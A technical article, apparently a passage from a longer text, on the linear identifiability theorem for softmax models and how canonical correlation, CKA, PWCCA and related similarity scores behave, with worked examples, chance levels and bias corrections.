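# Testing linear identifiability with canonical correlation, centered kernel alignment and model stitching

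## The theorem and what it predicts

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that a large class of neural networks is linearly identifiable. If two networks in the class assign the same probability to every output for every input, then a single invertible matrix turns each vector that one network computes just before its last layer into the other network's vector for the same input. The class includes GPT-style language models, many classifiers, and contrastive learners, which train by picking the true match for an input out of a set of candidates.

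Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights end up with different weights, but they often behave alike. Researchers have long asked whether such networks also represent their inputs alike. The theorem answers this question for the ideal case in which the networks behave identically. Researchers usually measure how close trained networks come to that case with canonical correlation, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and model stitching. What these methods can establish depends on the exact terms of the theorem.

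### The model family

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and puts out another, and the vector that a layer puts out for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. In the networks at issue here the last step is simple. By then the network has turned the input x into a vector f(x) with m entries, the embedding of x. For each possible output y it also has a vector g(y) of the same width m, the unembedding of y. The inner product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, is the logit of y, a raw score for that output. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

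p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z)), where the sum runs over all possible outputs z.

The probability p(y|x) is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x)·g(y) is the logit for y. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

A next-token predictor such as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has this form. The input x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or a piece of one), f is the whole transformer network up to its last layer, and g is a look-up table with one vector per token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the smallest of its four public versions has a width of 768. In an image classifier, x is a picture, y is a class label, and g(y) is the final layer's weights for class y. Many classifiers also add a fixed bias to each logit. Roeder and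 colleagues include this bias in the dot product by appending a constant 1 to f(x) and the bias to g(y). The proof below also works if the bias is kept separate, but a constant vector is then added to the linear map.

Contrastive learners have the same form, except that the set of possible outputs varies from input to input. In one case Roeder and colleagues tested, the network receives the top patch of an image and has to pick the bottom patch of the same image from a set that also contains patches of other images. Here g is itself a network that computes a vector for each candidate. The masked language model BERT belongs to this family too, but Word2Vec, a method for learning word vectors, does not, because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

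All of this constrains only the last step, so the function f can be any network. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that the two models being compared may differ in architecture and number of layers, as long as they share the width m and the set of outputs.

### The theorem and its proof

Statisticians call a model identifiable when equal distributions imply equal parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Roeder and colleagues therefore studied the identifiability of the functions f and g instead of the weights.

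Even then, the embeddings may not be exactly equal. For any invertible m×m matrix A, replacing every embedding f(x) with A f(x) and every unembedding g(y) with (A⁻¹)ᵀ g(y), where ᵀ marks the transpose, leaves every logit unchanged because the two changes cancel in the inner product. No amount of input-output data could therefore distinguish the new model from the old. The theorem shows that the embeddings can differ only by an invertible linear transformation of this kind.

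The theorem needs one assumption about the models, called the diversity condition. The embeddings f(x) and the differences between unembeddings, g(y) − g(y₀), must each span all m dimensions. Spanning m dimensions takes at least m differences, so the model needs at least m + 1 outputs. This is easy to meet for a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a width in the hundreds or thousands, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for GPT-2.

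Now suppose that two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same width and the same outputs, that p(y|x) = p′(y|x) for every x and y, and that (f, g) meets the diversity condition. Pick any output y₀ as a reference point. Equal probabilities have equal ratios, so

p(y|x) / p(y₀|x) = p′(y|x) / p′(y₀|x).

Within each model the two probabilities have the same denominator, the sum over all outputs. It cancels, which leaves

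exp(f(x)·g(y)) / exp(f(x)·g(y₀)) = exp(f′(x)·g′(y)) / exp(f′(x)·g′(y₀)).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x)·[g′(y) − g′(y₀)].

This is a linear equation that ties one model's embedding of x to the other's. A single such equation cannot fix the m entries of f(x), but m independent ones can. By the diversity condition there are outputs y₁, …, yₘ whose differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Write these differences as the columns of a matrix L, and write the differences for the same outputs in the other model as the columns of L′. The m equations then become

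Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

Since the columns of L are independent, L has an inverse, and

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

Neither L nor L′ depends on x, so the same matrix A applies to every input. A is invertible because the vectors f(x) span all m dimensions, which would be impossible if A had rank less than m.

The unembeddings follow from the same equation. Substituting A f′(x) for f(x) and using the fact that the vectors f′(x) also span the space, one finds

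g(y) − g(y₀) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ [g′(y) − g′(y₀)].

Differences of unembeddings thus transform by the inverse transpose of A, which compensates for A as in the construction above. The unembeddings can also differ by a shift b shared by all outputs, g(y) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ g′(y) + b, because adding b to every unembedding adds the same number, f(x)·b, to every logit of x and leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Roeder and colleagues' definition of linear identifiability omits this shift, so it is slightly too strong for g. Nielsen and colleagues include the shift in their proof in the 2026 paper and remove it by centring the unembeddings so that they sum to zero.

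The 2020 proof assumes that L and L′ are both invertible, whereas the 2026 version requires diversity in only one of the models, because equal outputs then imply diversity in the other. The 2026 version also includes the converse, that if a matrix A links the embeddings and its inverse transpose links the differences of unembeddings, then the output distributions are equal.

The formula for A contains only the two models' unembeddings, so one can calculate the map between the embeddings without computing any embeddings. With the smallest version of GPT-2, one would pick 768 differences out of some 50,000, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that every choice with an invertible L yields the same A when the models' distributions are equal. The theorem therefore predicts which linear map should fit, as well as that one exists. A researcher could test this by calculating A from the final-layer weights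 of two models, applying it to one model's embeddings, and measuring how far the result lies from the other's.

### An example in two dimensions

For example, a classifier with three outputs, cat, dog and bird, and embeddings of width 2 might have the unembeddings g′(cat) = (2, 0), g′(dog) = (0, 1) and g′(bird) = (−1, −1). We can make a stretched version by applying A = diag(10, 1) to the embeddings, which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The unembeddings are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A, which divides their first coordinate by 10, so the stretched model has g(cat) = (0.2, 0), g(dog) = (0, 1) and g(bird) = (−0.1, −1). The results for three inputs are as follows.

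| Input | Embedding in the original model | Embedding in the stretched model | Logits for cat, dog, bird in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 2, 1, −2 |
| b | (2, 1) | (20, 1) | 4, 1, −3 |
| c | (1, 3) | (10, 3) | 2, 3, −4 |

The original and stretched models produce the same logits, and therefore the same probabilities. Both put the probability that input a is a cat at 72%. But stretching changes the geometry. It increases the distance between a and b from 1 to 10 and leaves the distance between a and c at 2, so a's nearest neighbour changes from b to c.

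The formula recovers the stretch from the unembeddings. With cat as the reference point, the columns of L′ are (−2, 1) and (−3, −1), and those of L are (−0.2, 1) and (−0.3, −1). Then (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ is the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, which is A.

### What follows from the theorem and what does not

For model families and conditions like those above, the theorem predicts that models with equal output distributions have linearly equivalent final-layer embeddings. It does not imply several other things that one might expect.

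The matrix A can stretch some directions and shrink others by any factor, as in the example, so it can change distances, angles and nearest neighbours. A similarity measure that is invariant to rotations but not to such stretching can give a low score to a pair of models that fits the theorem perfectly.

The theorem also implies nothing about earlier layers. The proof works because the model combines the final embedding with the unembeddings through an inner product, which is linear, whereas an earlier layer affects the output through further nonlinear layers. If one layer applies an invertible nonlinear distortion to its representation and the next layers undo it, the outputs and final embeddings stay the same, but the representation in between can be far from a linear map of the original. Roeder and colleagues therefore describe the earlier layers of GPT-2 as "not necessarily" identifiable.

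Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend the theory to such layers but need two further assumptions. The network's outputs must already be identifiable, and the part of the network from the layer in question to those outputs must be locally bi-Lipschitz with a constant 1 + L, which means roughly that it neither stretches nor shrinks small distances by more than that factor. (This L is a number, unrelated to the matrix above.) The representations of two optimally trained models then agree up to a rigid map (a rotation, reflection or translation), with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This bound is zero when the later layers preserve distances exactly (L = 0) and grows as they distort distances more. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the bi-Lipschitz condition is hard to test empirically, though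 they point to earlier work in which common regularisation techniques push networks towards it. A mismatch in a middle layer between an arbitrary pair of trained networks therefore does not contradict any of these results.

The theorem applies only to models whose outputs are exactly equal, because each step of the proof uses an exact equality. Nearly equal outputs do not ensure nearly linear equivalence. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a small KL divergence between two models (the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) does not guarantee similar representations.

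The conclusion also need not hold when the diversity condition fails. Suppose a classifier has only two classes and embeddings of width 2. It then has only one difference of unembeddings, say (1, 0), so the second coordinate of f(x) has no effect on the probabilities. Two models could agree on every output even if one sets that coordinate to zero and the other sets it to an arbitrary function of the input. With ten classes and a width of 64, the differences span at most nine dimensions, leaving at least 55 unconstrained. In the conference version of *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) concede that the requirement may be restrictive for classifiers with few classes, and present their result as one about representation learning, with classifiers as "an interesting curiosity". Nelson and colleagues cite a weaker result for such models, an extension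 by Marconato and colleagues (2025) that establishes linear equivalence on a subspace of the representation and also covers pairs of models with different widths.

A model can meet the diversity condition but come close to failing it. Roeder and colleagues argue that, with random initialisation and training, L is exactly singular with probability zero. It can still be nearly singular, with one difference almost a linear combination of the others. This does no harm if two models' outputs are exactly equal, but trained models agree only roughly, and inverting a nearly singular L magnifies their small disagreements along the directions where its singular values are small. Roeder and colleagues propose choosing other outputs until L is better conditioned, and leave a fuller analysis to future work.

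Two models can be linearly equivalent even if their representations have little to do with whatever produced the data. Nelson and colleagues call recovery of the hidden factors behind the data "structural identifiability". The theorem concerns only what they call "statistical identifiability", which is consistency across training runs.

### A premise to check as well as a conclusion

Because the theorem is proved, experiments can only test whether trained networks satisfy its premise closely enough for its conclusion to hold in practice.

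In principle, training pushes models towards satisfying the theorem's premise. Language models and classifiers train by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data. If the model family is rich enough to match them exactly, every perfectly trained model has the same output distribution, and the theorem applies to any two of them. Nelson and colleagues explicitly connect equal distributions to perfect optimisation on infinite data. Real training falls short of this. Roeder and colleagues call linear identifiability an asymptotic property, meaning it holds in the limit of infinite data and exact estimation. Nielsen and colleagues state in the 2026 paper that independently trained models will almost never have exactly equal distributions, even when trained on the same data.

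So a comparison of embeddings is hard to interpret by itself. If two models' embeddings are not linearly related, most likely the models' outputs differed or the diversity condition failed, and neither would contradict the theorem. A good match is ambiguous too, because embeddings can be linearly equivalent when the outputs are not equal. For example, doubling every unembedding of the cat, dog and bird classifier leaves its embeddings unchanged but raises the probability of "cat" for input a from 72% to 88%. An informative test would report, alongside any score for the embeddings, how far apart the two models' output distributions are on the tested inputs and whether the embeddings and the differences of unembeddings span the full width.

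The choice of score is another source of error, because the common tools do not all measure linear equivalence. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate most strongly, and mean CCA, the average of those correlations, is 1 when the representations are linearly equivalent. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two representations' matrices of similarities between inputs. It is unchanged by rotations and uniform rescaling but can change under a stretch like diag(10, 1). Model stitching passes one frozen model's representation through a small fitted map into the remaining layers of another frozen model and measures how well the combination performs.

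## What each similarity score can and cannot show

Mean CCA, CKA and related measures compare two matrices of embeddings, X from one model and Y from the other. Both models receive the same n inputs, and row i of each matrix is the embedding of input i, with one column per coordinate. Both matrices have m columns here, because the theorem compares models of equal width. From here on, X and Y are centred by subtracting each column's mean, which removes any constant vector that separates the two sets of embeddings, such as the one that appears when a classifier keeps its biases apart from the inner product. X and Y are linearly equivalent when Y = XA for some invertible matrix A, which multiplies from the right because the embeddings are now rows.

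A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either matrix leaves the score unchanged. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing a measure that is invariant to exactly those transformations under which one regards two representations as equivalent. For the theorem, these are the invertible linear maps.

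### The formulas

Canonical correlation analysis looks for a linear combination of X's columns and a linear combination of Y's columns whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the n inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. The procedure then repeats, with the condition that each new combination is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same matrix, until there are m correlations. In practice one replaces X by a matrix Q_X whose columns have unit length, are perpendicular to each other and span the same space as the columns of X, and does the same for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, and

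mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ) / m.

Multiplying X by an invertible matrix changes its columns but not the space they span, so every ρᵢ stays the same. Some researchers average the squares instead:

mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₘ²) / m = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / m,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Since no correlation exceeds 1, this is never higher than mean CCA.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the score of the same name for neural networks. Before computing the correlations, SVCCA reduces each matrix to its top principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. Raghu and colleagues generally keep enough components to account for 99% of the variance. The score is the mean canonical correlation between the reduced matrices.

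Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights their correlations:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the combination of X's columns that belongs to ρᵢ, scaled to unit length, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The weight is larger for directions that account for more of X, but it also depends on the choice of axes. If a direction of length 10 lies along one coordinate, its weight is 10. If a 45° rotation spreads it over two coordinates, its weight becomes 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) defines the weight this way, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses the sum of the absolute values of hᵢ over the inputs. If hᵢ has unit length, that second weight doesn't depend on how much of X's variance lies along hᵢ, so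 PWCCA scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Linear regression gives the share of X's variance that the best linear prediction from Y explains:

R² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖².

Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA turns into this R² if one squares both the inner products in its weights and the correlations.

Procrustes distance allows only a rotation or reflection Q:

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values.

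Linear CKA, finally, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

We can also compute CKA from the n×n matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the inner product of each model's representations for every pair of inputs. If we flatten each matrix into one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The table shows how each transformation affects each score. Its last column gives the values a linearly equivalent pair can have, assuming more inputs than dimensions.

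| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Value for a linearly equivalent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 1 |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the same subspace survives the cut | anything from 0 to 1 |
| PWCCA | can change | unchanged | can change | 1 |
| R² for X from Y | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged for maps of Y only | 1 |
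| Procrustes distance | unchanged | changes, unless one first scales both matrices to the same size | can change | 0 or more |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | can change | above 0, up to 1 |

PWCCA and R² fail the survey's rule but still reach 1 for every linearly equivalent pair. PWCCA does so because it is a weighted average of the canonical correlations, which are all 1 for such a pair. Both measures can therefore confirm an exact linear relation. Values below 1 are harder to use because they depend on how far each model stretches its embeddings, which the theorem leaves arbitrary.

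Kornblith and colleagues argue against full linear invariance on other grounds. They regard the scale of each direction as part of what a network has learned, because gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions and networks trained from different starting weights tend to share their largest principal components. This is reasonable if the goal is to find out whether two networks have similar geometry. But the theorem implies nothing about geometry, so a measure they designed to detect it can be the wrong one for testing the theorem.

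### How truncation costs SVCCA its invariance

The abstract of the SVCCA paper describes the method as invariant to affine transformations, which are linear maps combined with shifts. This holds for the CCA step but not for the whole method, because a linear map can change which directions have the most variance and therefore which ones the SVD step keeps.

Suppose X has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1. The first accounts for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA keeps it and drops the second. Now let Y = XA with A = diag(0.1, 10). The variances of Y's coordinates are 1 and 100, so SVCCA keeps only the second. The first coordinate of X and the second coordinate of Y are uncorrelated, so the SVCCA score is 0. Mean CCA for the same pair is 1.

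The effect also occurs in real networks, though their directions seldom swap so neatly. Raghu and colleagues compared batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron separately, with the layers just before them. They reported nearly perfect similarity and attributed the slight reduction to a change in which directions make up 99% of the variance.

SVCCA cuts low-variance directions because noise easily lowers their correlations. If two models carry the same signal with variance s in some direction, and each adds independent noise with variance 1, the correlation in that direction is s/(s + 1). This is 0.99 for s = 100, 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.01 for s = 0.01. A hundred directions with s = 0.01 would sharply lower mean CCA even though the noise is small compared with the embeddings as a whole. Roeder and colleagues give a different reason for using SVCCA, namely that noisy dimensions can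 produce spuriously high correlations. Both effects exist, because noise lowers the true correlation while a small sample raises the measured one.

A low SVCCA score may mean that the models are not linearly related, or that they are linearly related but stretch their embeddings differently. A high score shows that the retained directions match, but not whether the discarded ones do. Researchers can partly separate these cases by reporting the score at several cut-offs and with no cut-off.

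### Why large-variance directions dominate CKA

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CCA and CKA in terms of principal directions, which makes the difference between them easy to see. Let u₁, …, uₘ be the principal directions of X as vectors over the n inputs, each of unit length, and let λ₁, …, λₘ be the variances along them. Let w₁, …, wₘ and μ₁, …, μₘ be the same for Y. (The formulas need the variances only up to a common factor, which cancels.) Then

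mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / m

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) ).

CCA and CKA are both sums of the same squared overlaps ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩². CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two directions involved. In CKA, an overlap between two directions of variance 100 therefore counts 10,000 times as much as an overlap of the same size between two directions of variance 1.

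This weighting favors directions with more variance, which are not necessarily the ones that matter more for the output. The unembeddings can offset any stretch of the embeddings, so the variance of the embeddings alone does not show which directions the output depends on.

#### A low CKA for linearly equivalent representations

Let X be whitened, which means that its coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Let Y be the same representation with one direction scaled up by a factor of 10. Mean CCA is 1, since a linear map connects the two. For CKA, all the λᵢ are 1, one μⱼ is 100 and the others are 1. Matching directions overlap completely and the others not at all, so

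CKA = (100 + (m − 1)) / ( √m · √(10,000 + (m − 1)) ).

This is 101 / (1.414 × 100.005) = 0.71 when m = 2 and 199 / (10 × 100.49) = 0.20 when m = 100.

Two models can satisfy the theorem exactly and still have a CKA of 0.20 because one direction out of a hundred is stretched tenfold. The score falls with the width m because the stretched direction is only one of m equal directions in X but dominates the sum of squared variances for Y. With m = 100, it contributes 10,000 to that sum, and the other 99 directions together contribute 99. As the stretch grows, CKA approaches 1/√m, which is 0.1 for a width of 100 and 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. If X is whitened, no invertible linear map can make CKA lower than 1/√m.

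The floor exists only because X is whitened. In the SVCCA example above, where the variances are 100 and 1 in X and 1 and 100 in Y, CKA is (100 + 100) / 10,001 = 0.02 with just two dimensions. More extreme variances bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

Procrustes distance has a milder form of the same weakness. If we scale X and Y so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the squared distance ranges from 0 to 2. It is about 0.45 between the whitened representation and its stretched copy, for both m = 2 and m = 100.

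#### A high CKA for representations that mostly differ

Now suppose that each representation has 100 directions. One of them has variance 100 and is the same in both models. The other 99 have variance 1 and are unrelated between the models, so their overlaps are zero. (This requires at least 200 inputs, since 1 + 99 + 99 perpendicular directions must fit into the centred data.) Only the shared direction contributes to the sums:

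CKA = 100 × 100 / (10,000 + 99) = 0.99

mean CCA = 1/100 = 0.01.

CKA is within 0.01 of its maximum even though 99 of the two models' 100 dimensions are unrelated. The models can also give very different outputs if the unembeddings have large entries along those 99 directions. R² has an intermediate value of 100/199 = 0.50, because it weights each direction by its variance in X only and does not square that variance. When the representations are scaled to unit size, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.99, about halfway along its range.

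R² also depends on scale. If we shrink the shared direction of X from variance 100 to variance 1 and rescale the unembeddings to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same, but R² falls from 0.50 to 0.01. Mean CCA is 0.01 both before and after the change.

CKA can thus be low when the theorem's conclusion holds and high when it fails. In both cases it still works as a measure of geometry. In the stretched example, the distances between inputs differ between the models, and in the shared-direction example, they depend heavily on the one direction that both models have. Testing for linear equivalence requires mean CCA or R², but these have a different problem with small samples.

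### How many inputs a test needs

If two embeddings X and Y have width m, a linear map can send any m independent rows of X to any m rows of Y. The first m independent inputs (m + 1 if the embeddings are centred) therefore provide no evidence for or against a linear relation. Only additional inputs can test for one.

Kornblith and colleagues state the extreme case as a theorem. Suppose that multiplying X by an invertible matrix never changes the score s(X, Z), and that X and Y are n×m matrices of rank n, which requires m ≥ n. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. They prove this by adding m − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X₊, doing the same with Y to get Y₊, and setting A = X₊⁻¹Y₊. Then A is invertible and XA = Y, so the two scores are equal. All rank-n representations of width m therefore get the same score against a given Z, whether they come from a trained network or are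 random. With centred data the rank is at most n − 1, but the argument is otherwise the same.

Some canonical correlations can equal 1 for unrelated representations even when the width m is well below the number of inputs n. The centred columns of X and Y span two m-dimensional spaces inside a space of n − 1 dimensions. If 2m is more than n − 1, the two spaces must share at least 2m − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. With m = 768 and n = 1,000, at least 537 of the 768 correlations are 1 for any two full-rank representations.

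#### The chance level of CCA

One can calculate what score unrelated data would get by shuffling. Keep the rows of X in place and put the rows of Y in a random order, so that each embedding in X now has the embedding of some other input as its partner. The directions uᵢ and wⱼ are centred unit vectors in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and averaging over all possible orders spreads wⱼ evenly over that space. The average squared overlap ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² is therefore 1/(n − 1). There are m² such overlaps in the formula for mean squared CCA, so its average over all shuffles is m² / (m(n − 1)), or

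m / (n − 1).

Independent data have about the same expected score. For m = 768 and n = 2,000 it is 768/1,999 = 0.38.

Roeder and colleagues' test on GPT-2 used up to 768 principal components and about 2,000 sentences. If each sentence contributed one row to the matrices, a mean squared correlation of 0.38 with all 768 components would be no better than chance. If each token contributed a row, there were many times more rows and the chance level was correspondingly lower.

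Mean CCA has a higher chance level than its squared version, because a correlation between 0 and 1 is larger than its square. For independent Gaussian data, random matrix theory gives approximate values for all the correlations. The table is based on this approximation, with 2,000 inputs and the four numbers of components that Roeder and colleagues used.

| Components kept | Mean squared correlation by chance | Mean correlation by chance | Largest correlation by chance |
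|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 768 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

With 768 components, unrelated data would have a mean CCA of about 0.55, and at least one pair of directions would correlate at 0.97. A raw score of 0.55 would therefore be no evidence of a relation, though it would be strong evidence with 16 components. SVCCA's chance level depends on the number of components kept, not the models' full width, so keeping a small, fixed number makes the score largely insensitive to width, as Gröger and colleagues observe.

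Gröger and colleagues also report that for unrelated data, mean CCA peaks when the width m is close to the sample count n, then declines roughly as n/m. Beyond the peak, at most n − 1 correlations are nonzero, and all of these equal 1. The mean falls only because their sum is divided by a growing m, so the lower score still carries no information about the models.

#### The bias of CKA

CKA is not invariant to linear maps, so the theorem about width and sample size does not cover it, but its usual estimate is too high in small samples. The shuffling argument gives the size of the bias. Putting 1/(n − 1) for every squared overlap into the formula for CKA yields an average of

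√(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1), where D_X = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² and D_Y is the same for the μⱼ.

D_X is an effective number of dimensions. It equals m if all directions have the same variance, and is smaller if a few of them dominate. For example, D_X is 3.9 if one direction has variance 100 and 99 have variance 1. With 2,000 inputs, the chance level would then be 0.002 for CKA and 0.05 for mean squared CCA. CKA concentrates on large-variance directions, which makes it unsuitable for testing linear equivalence but also less prone to chance agreement.

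The bias is large when the variance is spread out. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation for the CKA of random matrices, which reduces to m/(m + n + 1) when both have n rows and m columns. With m = 768 and n = 2,000, this is 0.28. The paper also compares a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices of between 10 and 250,000 columns. The approximate CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, although none of the matrices are related. CKA approaches 1 when both matrices have far more columns than rows.

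Width inflates the score of related representations as well. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs in which every coordinate of one representation has correlation ρ with the same coordinate of the other. The true CKA, meaning its value with unlimited data, is ρ². They prove that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the width grows, whatever ρ is. For ρ = 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25, but the measured CKA is close to 1 when the representations are wide enough. Comparing CKA across models of different widths on the same inputs can therefore show a trend that comes from width alone.

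The cause is the diagonal of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input's embedding with itself, which is positive in both models even if the models are unrelated. When the coordinates are independent, the diagonal entries grow in proportion to the width of the representation, and the off-diagonal entries grow more slowly. In wide representations, both matrices therefore resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, and hence each other.

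Recording only some of the neurons in a population, as is usual in neuroscience, has the opposite effect and lowers similarity scores. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) proves that CCA, computed on the top ten components, and CKA then underestimate the similarity of the full populations, because the principal directions of the sample differ from those of the whole. When the paper compared activations of an image network with random low-dimensional projections of the same activations, CKA dropped as the projections got smaller. Researchers who compare artificial models can avoid this problem because they have access to every coordinate. If the width exceeds the number of inputs, adding inputs is better than discarding coordinates at random, and text is plentiful for the final layer of a language model.

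### Controls

One control is to fit the linear map on some inputs and score it on others. For unrelated Gaussian data with m = 768 and 2,000 inputs, regression explains 38% of the variance on the inputs used for fitting, but its held-out R² is about −0.6, which is worse than guessing the mean. A linearly equivalent pair scores 1 on both. The same split works for CCA, with the canonical directions found on the first set and their correlations computed on the second, where the correlations for unrelated data average zero. The fitting set must contain more inputs than the model has dimensions, or the data do not determine the map.

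The inputs should preferably also be ones the networks were not trained on. Roeder and colleagues' procedure computes CCA on a subset of the training data. Training pushes both models towards the same answers on those inputs, so the models may agree more closely on them than on other inputs. But the theorem's conclusion concerns all inputs.

Shuffling pairs is useful when no formula for the chance level is available. Gröger and colleagues turn it into a general correction. They compute the score for the true pairing and for K random ones (200 in their experiments on synthetic data), take as a threshold τ the value that only 5% of these scores exceed, and report

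max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ),

where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible. With τ = 0.39, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.18, and a perfect score remains 1. In their tests on independent random matrices, with up to 2,048 columns and between 128 and 4,096 rows, the corrected scores stayed at zero while the raw ones rose with width.

The method assumes that if the representations are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely. Tokens from the same sentence violate this assumption because neighbouring tokens have related embeddings. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, such as moving whole groups of inputs together. They also show that searching many pairs of layers for the best match raises the score by chance, so one must repeat the whole search for each shuffle. A test of the theorem does not need this search, because the theorem specifies the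 final layer in both models.

Beating the shuffled score shows only that two representations have something in common, which is almost certain for two models trained on the same task and data. By the theorem, models with equal outputs should score 1, so the distance from 1 matters more than the distance from chance.

For some measures there are estimators that remove the bias directly. Mean squared CCA is the R² of a regression that predicts whitened X from Y, as Kornblith and colleagues show, so the textbook adjustment for R² applies:

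adjusted score = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − 1 − m).

The corrected score is 0 when the raw score is at the chance level, m/(n − 1), and a perfect raw score stays at 1. With m = 768 and n = 2,000, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.35.

The simplest correction for linear CKA is to delete the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ before comparing them. A more general correction, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in an updated version of their paper, replaces each of the three terms in CKA with an unbiased estimate. The debiased score can range from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues used it to compare brain recordings from people looking at pictures with two image networks shown the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings barely lowered ordinary CKA for functional MRI and did not lower it at all for magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased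 CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. For the correctly paired data, it was slightly positive for functional MRI and showed no alignment for magnetoencephalography, so ordinary CKA's high scores came almost entirely from the shape of the matrices and the general structure of the recordings.

Debiasing brings the estimate closer to the CKA that unlimited data would give, but it does not make CKA invariant to linear maps. If one direction of a whitened representation of width 100 is stretched tenfold, the CKA between the original and the stretched copy is 0.20 even with unlimited data.

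## Canonical correlation between separately trained models

The direct way to test the theorem is to train two models on the same data from different starting weights and compute the canonical correlations between their final embeddings. Roeder and colleagues began with a simulation designed to meet every assumption, then moved on to contrastive learning on photographs, and finally to GPT-2 models that others had trained. They present the results as plots and give hardly any scores in the text, so their evidence consists mostly of trends.

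### A simulation with two-dimensional embeddings

In the simulation, the inputs are points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 3, padded with 20 coordinates of noise. Eighteen sectors divide the plane around the origin, and the network predicts which sector each point lies in. The embeddings are two-dimensional, so the diversity condition requires only three classes.

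Roeder and colleagues also wanted to be sure that the networks could represent the true relation between points and labels, so they trained one network on the sectors and used its predictions as the labels for two new networks. These had the same architecture but different starting weights. The mean CCA between their embeddings rose during training and levelled off at its maximum after about 4,000 steps. After the best linear alignment, a plot of one model's first coordinate against the other's was nearly a straight line.

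Mean squared CCA suits this two-dimensional case well because no dimensions need to be truncated and its chance level is only 2/(n − 1), or 0.002 for 1,000 points. But chance is too low a benchmark for two networks that have learned the same task.

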